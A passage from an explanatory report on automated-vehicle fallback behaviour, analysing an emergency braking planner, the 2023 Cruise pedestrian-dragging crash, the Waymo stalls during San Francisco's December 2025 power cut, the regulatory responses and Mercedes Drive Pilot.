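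3. The electronics send a continuous "still alive" signal. If the signal stops, a second valve opens and releases stored pressure to the brakes.
4. The first valve stays where it was at the moment of failure, so the car brakes at the chosen strength until it stops.

The planner assumes that a mechanical lock, weak enough for a person to overcome, holds the steering wheel at its current angle. The car then follows a circular arc, and the planner only has to choose where on that arc to stop. The exact moment of failure is unknown, so the planner compares the expected risk over all possible moments within the interval.

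A failure can also occur while the valve is moving between settings. This matters if, for example, one setting would stop the car before a railway crossing and the next would stop it beyond the tracks, because an intermediate setting could stop it on them. In such cases, another valve switches the system to full braking until the first valve has reached its new position. With this feature, the planner needs about 120 milliseconds per plan on a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer.

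The team tested the parts separately on closed sites. In 70 stops from about 30, 50 and 70 km/h with the hydraulic prototype, the stopping distances varied by less than 6 m for a given speed and valve setting. They tested the steering in another car without the prototype, stopping it 36 times from up to 80 km/h while a driver held the wheel straight. After 80 m, the standard deviation of the sideways position was 0.77 m. A car 1.8 m wide has 0.85 m to spare on each side of a 3.5 m lane, so if the errors follow a bell curve, it would cross a lane marking in about a quarter of such stops.

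The sideways error grows with distance, and the tests covered only about 90 m. A car travelling at 30 m/s has to brake at 5 m/s² or more to stop within that distance. Gentle braking on a motorway is one of the main benefits the team hopes for, but it would take the car well beyond the tested range. In simulations of a motorway entry and a left turn in town, the planner avoided dangerous stopping places. The team had not yet built the steering lock and had no realistic model of how other drivers would react, so it gives no figure for the gain in safety.

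The emergency planner is ordinary optimisation code, and the hydraulic part needs no software after the failure. But the planner gets the positions and predicted movements of other vehicles from the car's regular system, which could use neural networks. If a network misses a vehicle before the failure, the valve may be set too gently, and nothing can correct the setting afterwards.

The Karlsruhe system also cannot change lanes, so on a straight motorway it stops the car in its current lane, which goal-aware RSS is meant to avoid. Beyerer and colleagues mention an earlier approach for less severe failures, where perception and planning fail but basic electronic control of the steering and brakes still works. The car then uses predictions made before the failure to drive to a safe place, usually the side of the road.

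Such a car depends on other drivers even more than a car that follows goal-aware RSS does. In the four-stage example, the stored predictions would have to remain accurate for 14 seconds. If another driver brakes, a car with working sensors can detect this and give up on reaching the shoulder to avoid a crash, but a car that has lost its perception would carry on with the lane change.

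## The Cruise crash of October 2023: pulling over when the car should have stayed put

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath it. She survived with severe injuries. The pull-over was a minimal risk manoeuvre, meant to take the car out of traffic after a collision. Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that operated the car, carried paying passengers in highly automated vehicles with nobody at the wheel.

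Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators, and hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes of the crash. Cruise (2024) published the two reports together. Exponent worked from the car's recordings and questioned Cruise's engineers, so its times and speeds are the best available. But Cruise paid for the analysis and blacked out much of it before publication.

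### From the green light to the final stop

The robotaxi, a converted Chevrolet Bolt, was waiting at a red light in the right-hand lane, next to a Nissan with a human driver. Both cars set off when the light turned green. On the far side of the junction, a woman stepped into the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

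| Seconds before (−) or after (+) the robotaxi hit her | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | She enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in front of the Nissan | 15.0 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.55 m short of the point of impact | 18.4 mph |
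| −0.25 | The robotaxi starts to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | Its front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| +0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | braking |
| +1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| +1.83 | It starts to pull over | up to 7.7 mph |
| +5.8 | A fault monitor orders a stop | slowing |
| +8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet (6 m) further on | 0 |

The car stopped for a twentieth of a second, then moved again and came to rest with a rear wheel on the woman's legs. The Nissan's driver fled.

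### Braking half a second late

The robotaxi had been tracking the woman for 30 seconds before she stepped into the road. Its software correctly predicted that she would clear its lane in time, so the car accelerated while she was still in front of it. Koopman (2024), who researches automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that this may have broken a California rule requiring drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. If the car had held 13.5 mph after she left its lane, it would have been more than 6 m further back when she landed in front of it, and would have needed only about half the braking distance.

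Exponent calculated that, even at its actual speed, the car would have stopped just in time to avoid her if it had requested braking at the moment she landed. The request came about half a second later and reduced the impact speed by only 0.5 mph.

Exponent also suggests that the robotaxi might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision with her, which is hard to reconcile with the recorded speeds. When the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi was about 23 m from the point where it later hit her. It would have stopped in about 10 m if it had braked from 17.6 mph at 5 m/s² after a half-second delay. A human driver would have been less likely to stop in time, since Exponent estimates that people take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and then need more than a second to brake to a stop.

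The first impact therefore reflects the limits of the car's predictions, although many human drivers would have hit the pedestrian too. Exponent concludes, however, that an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and, unlike the car, would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

### How a raised leg became a side impact

After the Nissan hit the woman, the robotaxi's software recognised her only intermittently, and last did so 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. The software still detected that something occupied the space ahead and braked for it.

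The car pulled over because Cruise's software was wrong about the pedestrian's position, not because it failed to recognise her as a pedestrian. When choosing a response to a collision, the software put motor vehicles and other large objects in one group. It treated everything else, including anything it could not identify, as a vulnerable road user, meaning a person outside a vehicle. It therefore treated her the same way as a pedestrian it had recognised.

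Exponent's description allows a partial reconstruction of how the software chose its response:

1. Sensor signals exceed a threshold, and the software registers a collision.
2. It takes the object's tracked position just before the impact and works out whether the contact was at the front, the rear, the left or the right.
3. It combines the side of the car, the type of object and other variables into a severity level.
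4. The severity level determines the manoeuvre. A severe collision leads to an emergency stop, after which the car stays where it is. A less severe one can lead to an "outermost lane stop", in which the car pulls over.

Just before the impact, the lidar sensors that the collision software used for tracking could detect only one of the woman's legs, which was raised and bent outwards towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car, although the front bumper hit her. It registered a side impact and pulled the car over.

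The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, so it met the location requirement for the manoeuvre without moving. But a second error, a wrong label for the edge of that lane in Cruise's map, made the software reject the spot. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed put despite misclassifying the collision as a side impact. Exponent calls the map error a contributing factor and the misclassification the root cause.

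Once the car was moving again, its software did not connect the available signs with a person. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to the left side camera from the impact to the final stop, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them. Two seconds into the pull-over, a wheel spun because her body was resisting the car's motion. The fault monitor treated the resulting mismatch in wheel speeds as a vehicle fault and stopped the car. Koopman notes that the manoeuvre could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet (30 m).

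### Which steps were learned

Exponent identifies one step as a neural network, a deep learning model that predicted where tracked road users would go. It calls the model "end-to-end", but the term here covers only the step from tracked objects to predicted paths. Almost five seconds before the impact, the predicted paths of the Nissan and the woman were consistent with a collision between them. But when planning its own path, the robotaxi's software checked only whether either of them would get in its way. It is not public whether that restriction was part of the network or of the planning code.

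Cruise blacked out most of the description of perception, but the system that failed to classify the legs was probably a neural network. Koopman suggests that its training data contained no pictures of legs sticking out from under the car.

The collision response seems to consist of hand-written rules, since it uses thresholds and distinguishes two groups of objects and four sides of the car. Exponent does not state this, and Cruise redacted even the titles of the tables in that part of the analysis. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, Smith criticises the extent of the redactions, which hide details as basic as the number of cameras.

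If this reading is right, the crash is a real case of error propagation, in which code that worked as written turned a wrong position into a dangerous action. Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed, so the problem falls under ISO 21448, the standard that SMIRK's developers followed, rather than ISO 26262.

### The recall

In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems (NHTSA recall 23E-086). Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) places the defect in the "Collision Detection Subsystem", which could make a car pull over when it should stay stopped. This could happen after a collision with a pedestrian who was low on the ground in the car's path.

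Cruise's remedy was an update to the same subsystem. The company stated that the update would have kept the car where it was on 2 October, but did not explain what the update changed. Engineers may have improved the estimate of where the impact occurred, or they may have programmed the car to stay put after any contact with a possible pedestrian. The second change would be more robust, because it would work even when the estimate was wrong. The recall report does not mention the mislabelled map or the failure to anticipate danger from a collision in the next lane.

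Cruise estimated from past driving data and simulations that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At 100 miles a day each, 950 cars would cover 10 million miles in 15 weeks and 100 million in just under three years. After the crash, Cruise's managers kept the fleet running, partly because they considered the event extremely rare. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, replies that a rare event can still carry an unacceptable risk if the harm is severe. Road deaths are also rare, and safety statistics commonly count them per 100 million miles.

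In January 2025, NHTSA closed its investigation of how Cruise's vehicles behaved around pedestrians, having analysed 2,759 reports from the company, five of which involved a collision with a pedestrian (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2025). Cruise had ceased operating by then, so there is no long public record of how well the remedy worked.

Cruise lost its California permits partly because of how it reported the crash. The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), issued on 24 October, cites both the pull-over and Cruise's failure to disclose it at a meeting the day after the crash. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging, and the company later agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over this omission. In November 2024, Cruise admitted a criminal charge of providing a false record to influence a federal investigation and accepted a $500,000 fine, according to the U.S.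 Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

### What "minimal risk" leaves open

Koopman's main technical lesson concerns the minimal risk condition. Despite the name, SAE International's definition does not require the lowest possible risk, and a car can increase the danger on its way to a stop. Koopman writes that pulling over is "far from the all-purpose 'minimal risk' strategy" that people sometimes take it to be.

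He proposes that a car should not move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who might be underneath it. The goal-aware proof in the previous section does not include this check.

Koopman also recommends that the car wait briefly for a remote operator. Cruise had staff in Arizona who could guide its cars, and the car requested help after the impact. They were connected to its video and sound within five seconds, but the car did not wait for an answer. One of them saw the woman thrown onto the bonnet, and another saw that the car was already pulling over.

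The only publicly known reason Cruise programmed an immediate pull-over is that it wanted the car to reach a minimal risk condition. Koopman suspects that public pressure contributed, because the city had complained for months about Cruise cars blocking streets. He also argues that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early. A person in the driving seat would probably have prevented the dragging by shutting the system down. Koopman's reconstruction relies on reports that Cruise commissioned, which he presumes favour the company, but the basic facts he uses are damaging to Cruise.

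### Was the policy sound on average?

A defender of Cruise could reply that pulling over is usually the right choice, as Kröger and Brettin judge it to be on motorways. NHTSA also noted, in a separate investigation of Cruise vehicles, that an immobilised car can increase the risk of a crash. Cruise's cars did not pull over after every collision, and the software would presumably have kept this one in place if it had registered a frontal impact. On this view, the policy was reasonable and failed because the software misclassified the impact.

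The evidence that moving a stopped car helps is weaker for city streets. GM Authority's *NHTSA Closes Investigation Regarding Cruise AV Hard Braking Issues* (2024) reports that no immobilised Cruise car had led to a crash or an injury in the incidents NHTSA reviewed. The agency found that the risk depended heavily on where the car stood and how visible it was. The automatic hazard lights made it more visible. A stranded robotaxi can cause problems other than crashes, but in this case the speed limit was 25 mph and the car was already in the outermost lane, so moving it would have had almost no benefit.

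The average is also taken over the wrong group of stops. Pulling over may well be best across all the stops where a robotaxi has a weak battery, a failed sensor or a dented door. But after a collision with something the software presumes to be a person, someone is far more likely to be lying next to the car or under it, so the same policy can be wrong.

The policy itself was flawed because it relied on one classification. When the software could not identify what the car had hit, it treated the object as a pedestrian, the worst case, but it used the object's estimated position even when the tracking was poor. Under the more cautious principle behind the Munich researchers' monitor, the software would have treated the impact as frontal unless it could rule this out.

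Even a correct classification would not have made the pull-over safe. A pedestrian who hits the side of a car can fall in front of its rear wheels. The rule that side impacts are less severe may hold for the force of the blow, but it does little to predict where the injured person ends up.

The car could have waited a minute for the remote operators instead of pulling over at once or blocking the lane indefinitely. If, for illustration, dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking the lane for that minute, moving off immediately would make sense only when the chance of someone being in the way was below one in 10,000, and nothing the robotaxi had sensed could justify that much confidence.

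### What to sense before moving off

At a minimum, an automated car's software must keep a record of people who were recently close to the car and have not left. The robotaxi's software lost track of a pedestrian whom another car had just hit a few metres away, and the robotaxi then moved off as if she had gone. A simple rule could have kept the car stopped until the software or a remote operator had accounted for her.

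Another robotaxi company, Waymo, had a similar failure in October 2025, when one of its cars ran over a cat in San Francisco. Mission Local (2025) describes a video in which a woman crouches by the front wheel, trying to coax the cat out. She steps back, and the car drives off within seconds. Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, told the outlet that Waymo's cars lack "object permanence", the understanding that something out of sight still exists.

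Memory does not help if someone crawls or falls into a blind zone unseen, so the car also needs to sense the space beside and beneath it. In May 2025, an electric scooter rider hit a stationary Zoox robotaxi, also in San Francisco, and fell to the ground next to it. The robotaxi began to move but did not touch the rider. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) explains that at under 0.5 m/s, the software could lose track of a person lying at certain places next to the car. Zoox corrected this with new software in 270 vehicles. Cameras or short-range sensors under the floor could cover the area that side sensors miss. In the Cruise crash, though, the side camera showed the woman's legs, but the car lacked a network that recognised them. Developers could train one on pictures of dummies in such positions.

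The car's motion can provide evidence of a collision even when the car can't see anyone. The anti-lock brakes intervened when the front wheel ran over the woman, 1.6 seconds before the car moved off again. Together with the registered impact, this was reason to suspect that something was under the car. The wheel slip came too late to prevent the dragging, but it could have triggered an immediate stop instead of one that took three seconds. Zoox has a separate system that detects impacts and alerts its remote staff, so a person can look even if the tracking software has lost the pedestrian.

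No single sensor would be enough to clear the car to move. Suppose there is a 30% chance that someone is under the car after a collision, and that an underfloor sensor detects 95% of such people and gives a false alarm in 1% of cases where no one is there. If the sensor reports nothing, the chance that someone is there is still about 2%. If a second sensor with the same performance and independent errors also reports nothing, the chance falls to about 0.1%, which is still ten times the limit in the example above. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a remote operator should have to approve the movement, and why the car should stay put if the operator's view is incomplete.

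Such a rule would cause few delays. In the reports NHTSA reviewed, it would have applied to the five collisions with pedestrians, plus any in which a car hit something it could not identify.

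## Waymo and other robotaxis: stopping where the car is in the way

Cruise's robotaxi caused some of its worst harm by moving off after a collision, but waiting for a person to confirm that it is safe to go has dangers too. On 20 December 2025, for example, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights in that area went dark. Driverless taxis belonging to Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, then stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes.

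### Waiting for a human answer

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where every driver halts and then goes in turn. Sometimes the car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may cross, and waits for the answer. The assistant is a person elsewhere who advises the car but does not steer or brake it. Waymo introduced these requests as a precaution during its early deployment, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

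Waymo has not said what triggers a request. Recognising an unlit signal in a camera image normally takes a neural network, and low confidence in the network's output could trigger the request. The instruction to wait for an answer is more likely to be ordinary code.

Waymo (2026) gave a timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi passenger services. Some traffic signals failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above the usual number and answers took longer. Some cars waited at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

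The cars drove through more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, so they could usually handle one. But Waymo has not said how many of these crossings needed an answer from a human.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of a kind that the CPUC requires companies to count, in which a car stands for at least two minutes and cannot proceed without outside help. That is almost two stops per car and at least 53 hours of standing in total. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. (Its summary also mentions over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which confuses stops with cars.)

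Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that some of the retrieved cars were parked out of the way. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives declined to say how long the disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

### Blocked crews and a busy hotline

The city's transport agency, fire department, police and emergency managers compiled their own records. In SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), they list 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. They believe the true number was higher, because staff put their core duties before record-keeping. Three cases affected the fire department:

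- At the substation fire, the first crew had to spend time moving a Waymo car so that other units could get in.
- An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 pm met a disabled Waymo car on the way. Staff called the company's hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- At another fire, a Waymo car blocked an additional unit. The city had sent robotaxi companies messages at 5:32 and 5:37 to avoid the area. At 5:53, a dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo.

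The city does not report whether these delays harmed anyone. Its dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on 31 calls to the hotline that afternoon and evening, mostly on hold. One employee was on the line for 53 minutes. Emergency calls from the public were about 40% above average that day, so the dispatchers had little time to spare. Immobilised Waymo cars also blocked public transport in seven incidents, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes. First responders recorded at least four incidents in which they moved the cars themselves, whereas Waymo knew of two.

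Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. A suspension prevents new trips, but cars already on the road still have to get past dark traffic signals to park or return to a depot.

### A fallback sized for separate problems

Human help is a reasonable fallback when a car's software is uncertain, and a small team can serve a large fleet if the cars need help at different times. Suppose each of the 829 cars needs help 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons such as a double-parked lorry or a fallen branch. On average, about eight cars would need help at once, and a team of 20 would almost always be enough.

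If a power cut makes a fifth of the cars request help at the same moment, the team receives 166 requests. At one minute per answer, the team needs more than eight minutes to answer them all, and by then the first cars have reached the next dark signal and may send another request. These figures are invented, except for the 829 cars, because Waymo did not disclose the ratio of remote assistants to cars when the city asked.

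Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The calculation for the small team assumes that requests are independent. Waymo told the city hearing that the surge had also delayed answers on the hotline for emergency crews. So the backup for a stuck car failed for the same reason as the original request.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith suggests further ways such a backlog can grow. He notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants may have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the software treats each car separately. Poor sorting and assignment of requests can also cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone would. If the power cut had disabled the mobile networks, the cars could have received no assistance.

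Smith also questions whether a car that depends on assistance in this way belongs at Level 4. If it merely pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, he thinks Level 3 is arguably the better classification.

Koopman called the failure "entirely foreseeable", according to Smart Cities Dive. The city had already seen a smaller version of it on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo's hotline without getting an effective response. The company dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

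Since the power cut, Waymo has added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also tell its cars that a whole region has lost power, so that they can cross without sending a request, a company manager said at the hearing (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This should prevent most of the requests that caused the backlog. But it also removes a human check when junctions are most disorderly, and Waymo has not said how often its assistants told a car not to cross.

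The update also covers only power cuts. After an earthquake, cars might request help with rubble, closed bridges and crowds in the road, possibly without a working mobile network. In an article in the Cyprus Mail, Koopman argues that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can handle such conditions, and Missy Cummings of George Mason University calls for federal rules that ensure backup remote operations. US Senator Markey (2026) questioned the companies and found that their policies and qualifications for remote assistants vary widely.

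### Wuhan and Austin

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China. The common cause seems to have been inside the fleet's own systems. Police suspected a system failure, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), but did not specify whether a neural network, ordinary code or a data connection had failed.

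Passengers could open the doors, but some hesitated to step out into heavy traffic, GDN Online reports. The police knew of no injuries. However, online videos showed other vehicles rear-ending some of the stopped cars, according to *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026).

Several robotaxis ended up in the wrong place during one emergency in Austin, Texas. On 1 March 2026, an ambulance heading to a mass shooting encountered a Waymo car stopped in the middle of the street. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting* reports Waymo's explanation that the car was on its way to collect a passenger, found the road blocked, began a U-turn and yielded to another ambulance halfway through. Yielding to an ambulance is normally correct, but a car that stops halfway through a U-turn may be standing across the road.

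The Austin Chronicle reports that the ambulance took another route and that city officials said the blockage had not affected patient care. Minutes later, firefighters found four or five more Waymo cars at a nearby junction, with ambulances backing up behind them. Police and firefighters tried for several minutes to wave the cars on, while the traffic light went through several cycles. The cars moved only after the responders contacted Waymo's remote assistants.

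A police lieutenant said that automated vehicles in Austin obey traffic signals more reliably than officers' directions. The city had also expected Waymo to keep its cars about 1,000 feet (300 m) from the scene with a geofence, a boundary on the cars' digital map, but the one Waymo set up was much smaller.

### A federal letter and a Californian deadline

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the developers of driverless systems about a clear pattern of vehicles driving into emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, or failing to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones (NHTSA, 2026). By March, first responders had physically taken control of Waymo cars during emergencies at least six times, according to a TechCrunch investigation cited in The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*.

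Morrison rejects the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases and calls the problem a "functional insufficiency", a term also used in ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise without a malfunction. A company therefore cannot answer the criticism by showing that nothing malfunctioned.

NHTSA said in its letter that it would schedule meetings by the end of July to hear the developers' solutions. The letter did not require a fix by then, despite some headlines. NHTSA said it would use its enforcement powers against developers that did not address significant safety concerns, but it named no specific penalty. The agency has also started to develop federal performance standards for automated vehicles.

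The companies' answers to NHTSA do not appear to be public. Earlier, in January, Waymo told the CPUC that the San Francisco power cut raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission needed to address in its rulemaking. At the city hearing in March, however, its representatives apologised, took responsibility for the communication gaps and agreed that first responders should not have to remove disabled cars.

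California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles in April 2026, and those on emergencies took effect on 1 July. Companies must answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*) and give responders access to a manual override (The Washington Times, 2026). When emergency officials send an electronic message to clear an area, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave and avoid the area (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026).

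Police can now issue a notice of noncompliance to the company, since there is no driver to receive a ticket. The company must then send details to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours in serious cases, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*.

The 30-second rule directly addresses the hotline delays, because a company can meet it during a disaster only if it has staff for the surge in calls. The two-minute rule may achieve less, because Covington reads the deadline as applying to the company's instruction, not the cars' departure, and a car stuck behind another robotaxi cannot obey.

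The power cut had little influence on the approval of Waymo's next expansion. The DMV had approved new areas in northern and southern California in November 2025, a month before the power cut. San Diego's transit agency then objected at the CPUC, warning that stalled cars could block its buses and trams as they had in San Francisco. CPUC staff asked Waymo how it protects passengers during major disruptions, but ruled the objection out of scope because road safety is the DMV's responsibility. The staff approved the expansion in August 2026 (CPUC, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026).

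### Deciding again after the stop

In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) criticise the assumption that less movement means less risk, which underlies the minimal risk condition, because it requires the surrounding traffic to adapt to a stationary car. They collect 11 incident reports, most involving robotaxis. In one, about ten robotaxis stopped together in San Francisco in 2023. In another, several cars partly blocked traffic in Austin while waiting out a storm.

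They recommend software that recognises people in authority and follows their gestures and spoken instructions, which the cars at the Austin shooting lacked. Such software would probably rely on neural networks and could make errors of commission, such as obeying a passer-by who waves. The collection cannot show how often stopping goes wrong, because it consists of cases that attracted attention.

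Kröger and Brettin treat the stop as a temporary state that someone has to resolve. A remote operator checks the car's condition and surroundings, then decides whether it should stay, rejoin traffic or "limp" to a better position. They cite earlier work on judging such stops by how often they happen, how risky the position is and how quickly someone ends them. In San Francisco, the power cut both increased the number of stops and slowed the response to them.

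A car that has stopped in a lane may therefore have good reason to move to the shoulder later, even if waiting was the right choice at first. Moving pays off if:

risk of moving < (risk per minute in the lane − risk per minute on the shoulder) × minutes left to wait

Suppose that standing in the lane carries 10 units of risk per minute, standing on the shoulder carries 1, and moving over carries 45. Moving is then worthwhile if the wait is longer than five minutes, so the car should stay where it is if the remote assistant will answer within one minute, but move if the queue is 15 minutes long. The software needs an estimate of the queue to make this choice. As the Cruise crash showed, it also has to rule out that anyone is lying next to the car or under it.

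Kröger and Brettin found that existing rules offer little guidance. Under EU law, a fully automated vehicle may leave a minimal risk condition only after a self-check or an operator has confirmed that the cause is gone. An ISO standard on minimal risk manoeuvres goes further and always requires human interaction before the car resumes operation. This is sensible for one car, but if hundreds stop at once, it creates the same queue as Waymo's confirmation requests. Kröger and Brettin also expect operators to make mistakes, especially when a sudden emergency follows a long period with little to do.

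The connection to a remote operator can also fail while the car is relying on it. Suppose a car reaches roadworks outside its operational design domain, and a remote operator guides it through. If the connection drops halfway, the car is left in a place where its own software was not designed to drive, and it may not be able to stop safely either.

*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* proposes allowing remote operation only where the car could still perform a minimal risk manoeuvre if the connection failed, since nobody can guarantee a reliable connection. A separate system built for this purpose would carry out the manoeuvre. In an earlier simulation by some of the same researchers, braking in a straight line was unsafe on a city street with another vehicle following.

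Applied to San Francisco, this principle would require a car to be able to clear the junction by itself before it relied on a remote assistant. The proposal is still a concept, illustrated with one example. It would not shorten the queue for assistance, but a car waiting outside the junction would do less harm.

### Fewer crashes, and what the count leaves out

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that Waymo's cars crashed 68% less often per mile than human drivers.

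The main difficulty in comparing automated vehicles with human drivers was that companies had to report even trivial contacts to NHTSA, while people do not report about half of all crashes to the police. The researchers took 1,692 reports on highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded those that were not real crashes, did not happen on public roads or occurred while a human was driving. For each of the remaining 736, they judged from the description whether a reasonable person would have told the police. The answer was "yes" or "maybe" for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver.

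Waymo is the only company that publishes enough mileage data for a comparison. Its cars covered about 50 million driverless miles in the period. The rates exclude motorways, where these cars did not yet operate without a driver:

| City | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers, crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
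| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The Austin figure is based on only two crashes. Waymo drove a larger share of its miles in San Francisco than human drivers did, and San Francisco has the lowest human crash rate of the four cities. Weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove still gives a reduction of about 67%, so the mix of cities does not explain the result.

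Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, partly because about half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty. Judging what people would report is subjective, but the researchers counted every "maybe" against the automated cars, and studies using other methods reached similar conclusions.

The cars' cautious stopping does not seem to have caused an unusual number of rear-end crashes, although the data can only partly test this. Other drivers ran into the back of a Waymo car in 13 two-vehicle crashes. Per mile, Waymo cars were hit this way 40% less often than human-driven cars, but the uncertainty is large enough that there may be no difference.

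But crash counts don't include an ambulance that arrives 40 minutes late because a robotaxi is in its way. The study period also ended a year before the power cut. A rate per mile, averaged over years of mostly ordinary driving, is a poor guide to a day when hundreds of cars need help at once.

Comparing the two kinds of harm would require data on the number, location and duration of stops, and on their effect on emergency crews. Robotaxi companies already report data on stops to the CPUC, but Waymo claims confidentiality for its regular figures. It released its totals for 20 December as an exception. San Francisco has asked the commission to reject such claims so that the city can use the data to plan for the next disaster.

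## What regulators require: UN rules, ISO standards and Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot

A carmaker that wants to sell an automated car to private buyers in Europe or Japan needs type approval, for which an authority examines the design before the first sale. Germany's vehicle authority approved Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system from Mercedes-Benz, in December 2021 under UN Regulation 157. Mercedes-Benz offered it in the S-Class and the electric EQS.

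### A car whose driver may look away

While Drive Pilot was on, the driver could use the car's screen for work or entertainment where the law allowed it. They could not sleep or leave the driver's seat, because the car might prompt them to take over. Mercedes-Benz's *Introducing DRIVE PILOT*, a safety report from February 2019, describes the design before the launch.

Drive Pilot's operational design domain was limited to motorways with at least two lanes in each direction, readable lane markings and no tunnels or toll booths, in fair weather and medium to dense traffic. A detailed digital map marked the permitted stretches. The car located itself on the map by satellite positioning with live corrections and, independently, by comparing the signs, poles and guardrails its sensors detected with those stored in the map. WardsAuto reports that in the United States the system was available only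 in California and Nevada, at up to 40 mph (64 km/h), and InsideEVs adds that it was available only in daylight.

Before taking over, the car centred itself in the lane and adjusted the gap to the vehicle ahead. It then followed traffic at a distance that grew with speed, much as ordinary ACC does. It could brake hard or steer to avoid a collision, for example if another car cut in or a large box lay in the lane. It used microphones to detect sirens and issued a takeover request when an emergency vehicle approached.

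The car combined data from radar, lidar, cameras and ultrasonic sensors. Mercedes-Benz does not mention a neural network when describing this perception system, although the camera software probably contained one. The company says it tests every line of code according to a defined plan, but such testing reveals little about a trained network.

openpilot stops acting when something goes wrong, because a supervising driver carries on. Drive Pilot could not do that with a driver who was looking at a screen, so Mercedes-Benz duplicated the sensors, computers, steering, brakes, data networks and power supply. After a single failure, the car could still drive while it carried out these steps:

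1. The system detects a fault or an approaching limit of its domain, or finds that the driver has ignored warnings about sleeping or leaving the seat. It issues a takeover request with a pulsing red display and sounds or vibrations, and interrupts whatever is on the screen.
2. It keeps driving, and avoids collisions if necessary, while it waits for the driver.
3. If the driver does not respond in time, it slows the car to a controlled stop and turns on the hazard lights.
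4. At standstill, it secures the car against rolling, calls for help and unlocks the doors.

With Drive Pilot, the driver was responsible for reaching the hard shoulder. Mercedes-Benz cites steering onto the shoulder as an example of what the driver may decide to do after taking over. This matches Bryant Walker Smith's reading of Level 3, in which the developer does not promise that the car will leave the traffic lane by itself.

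### Why Mercedes-Benz stopped offering it

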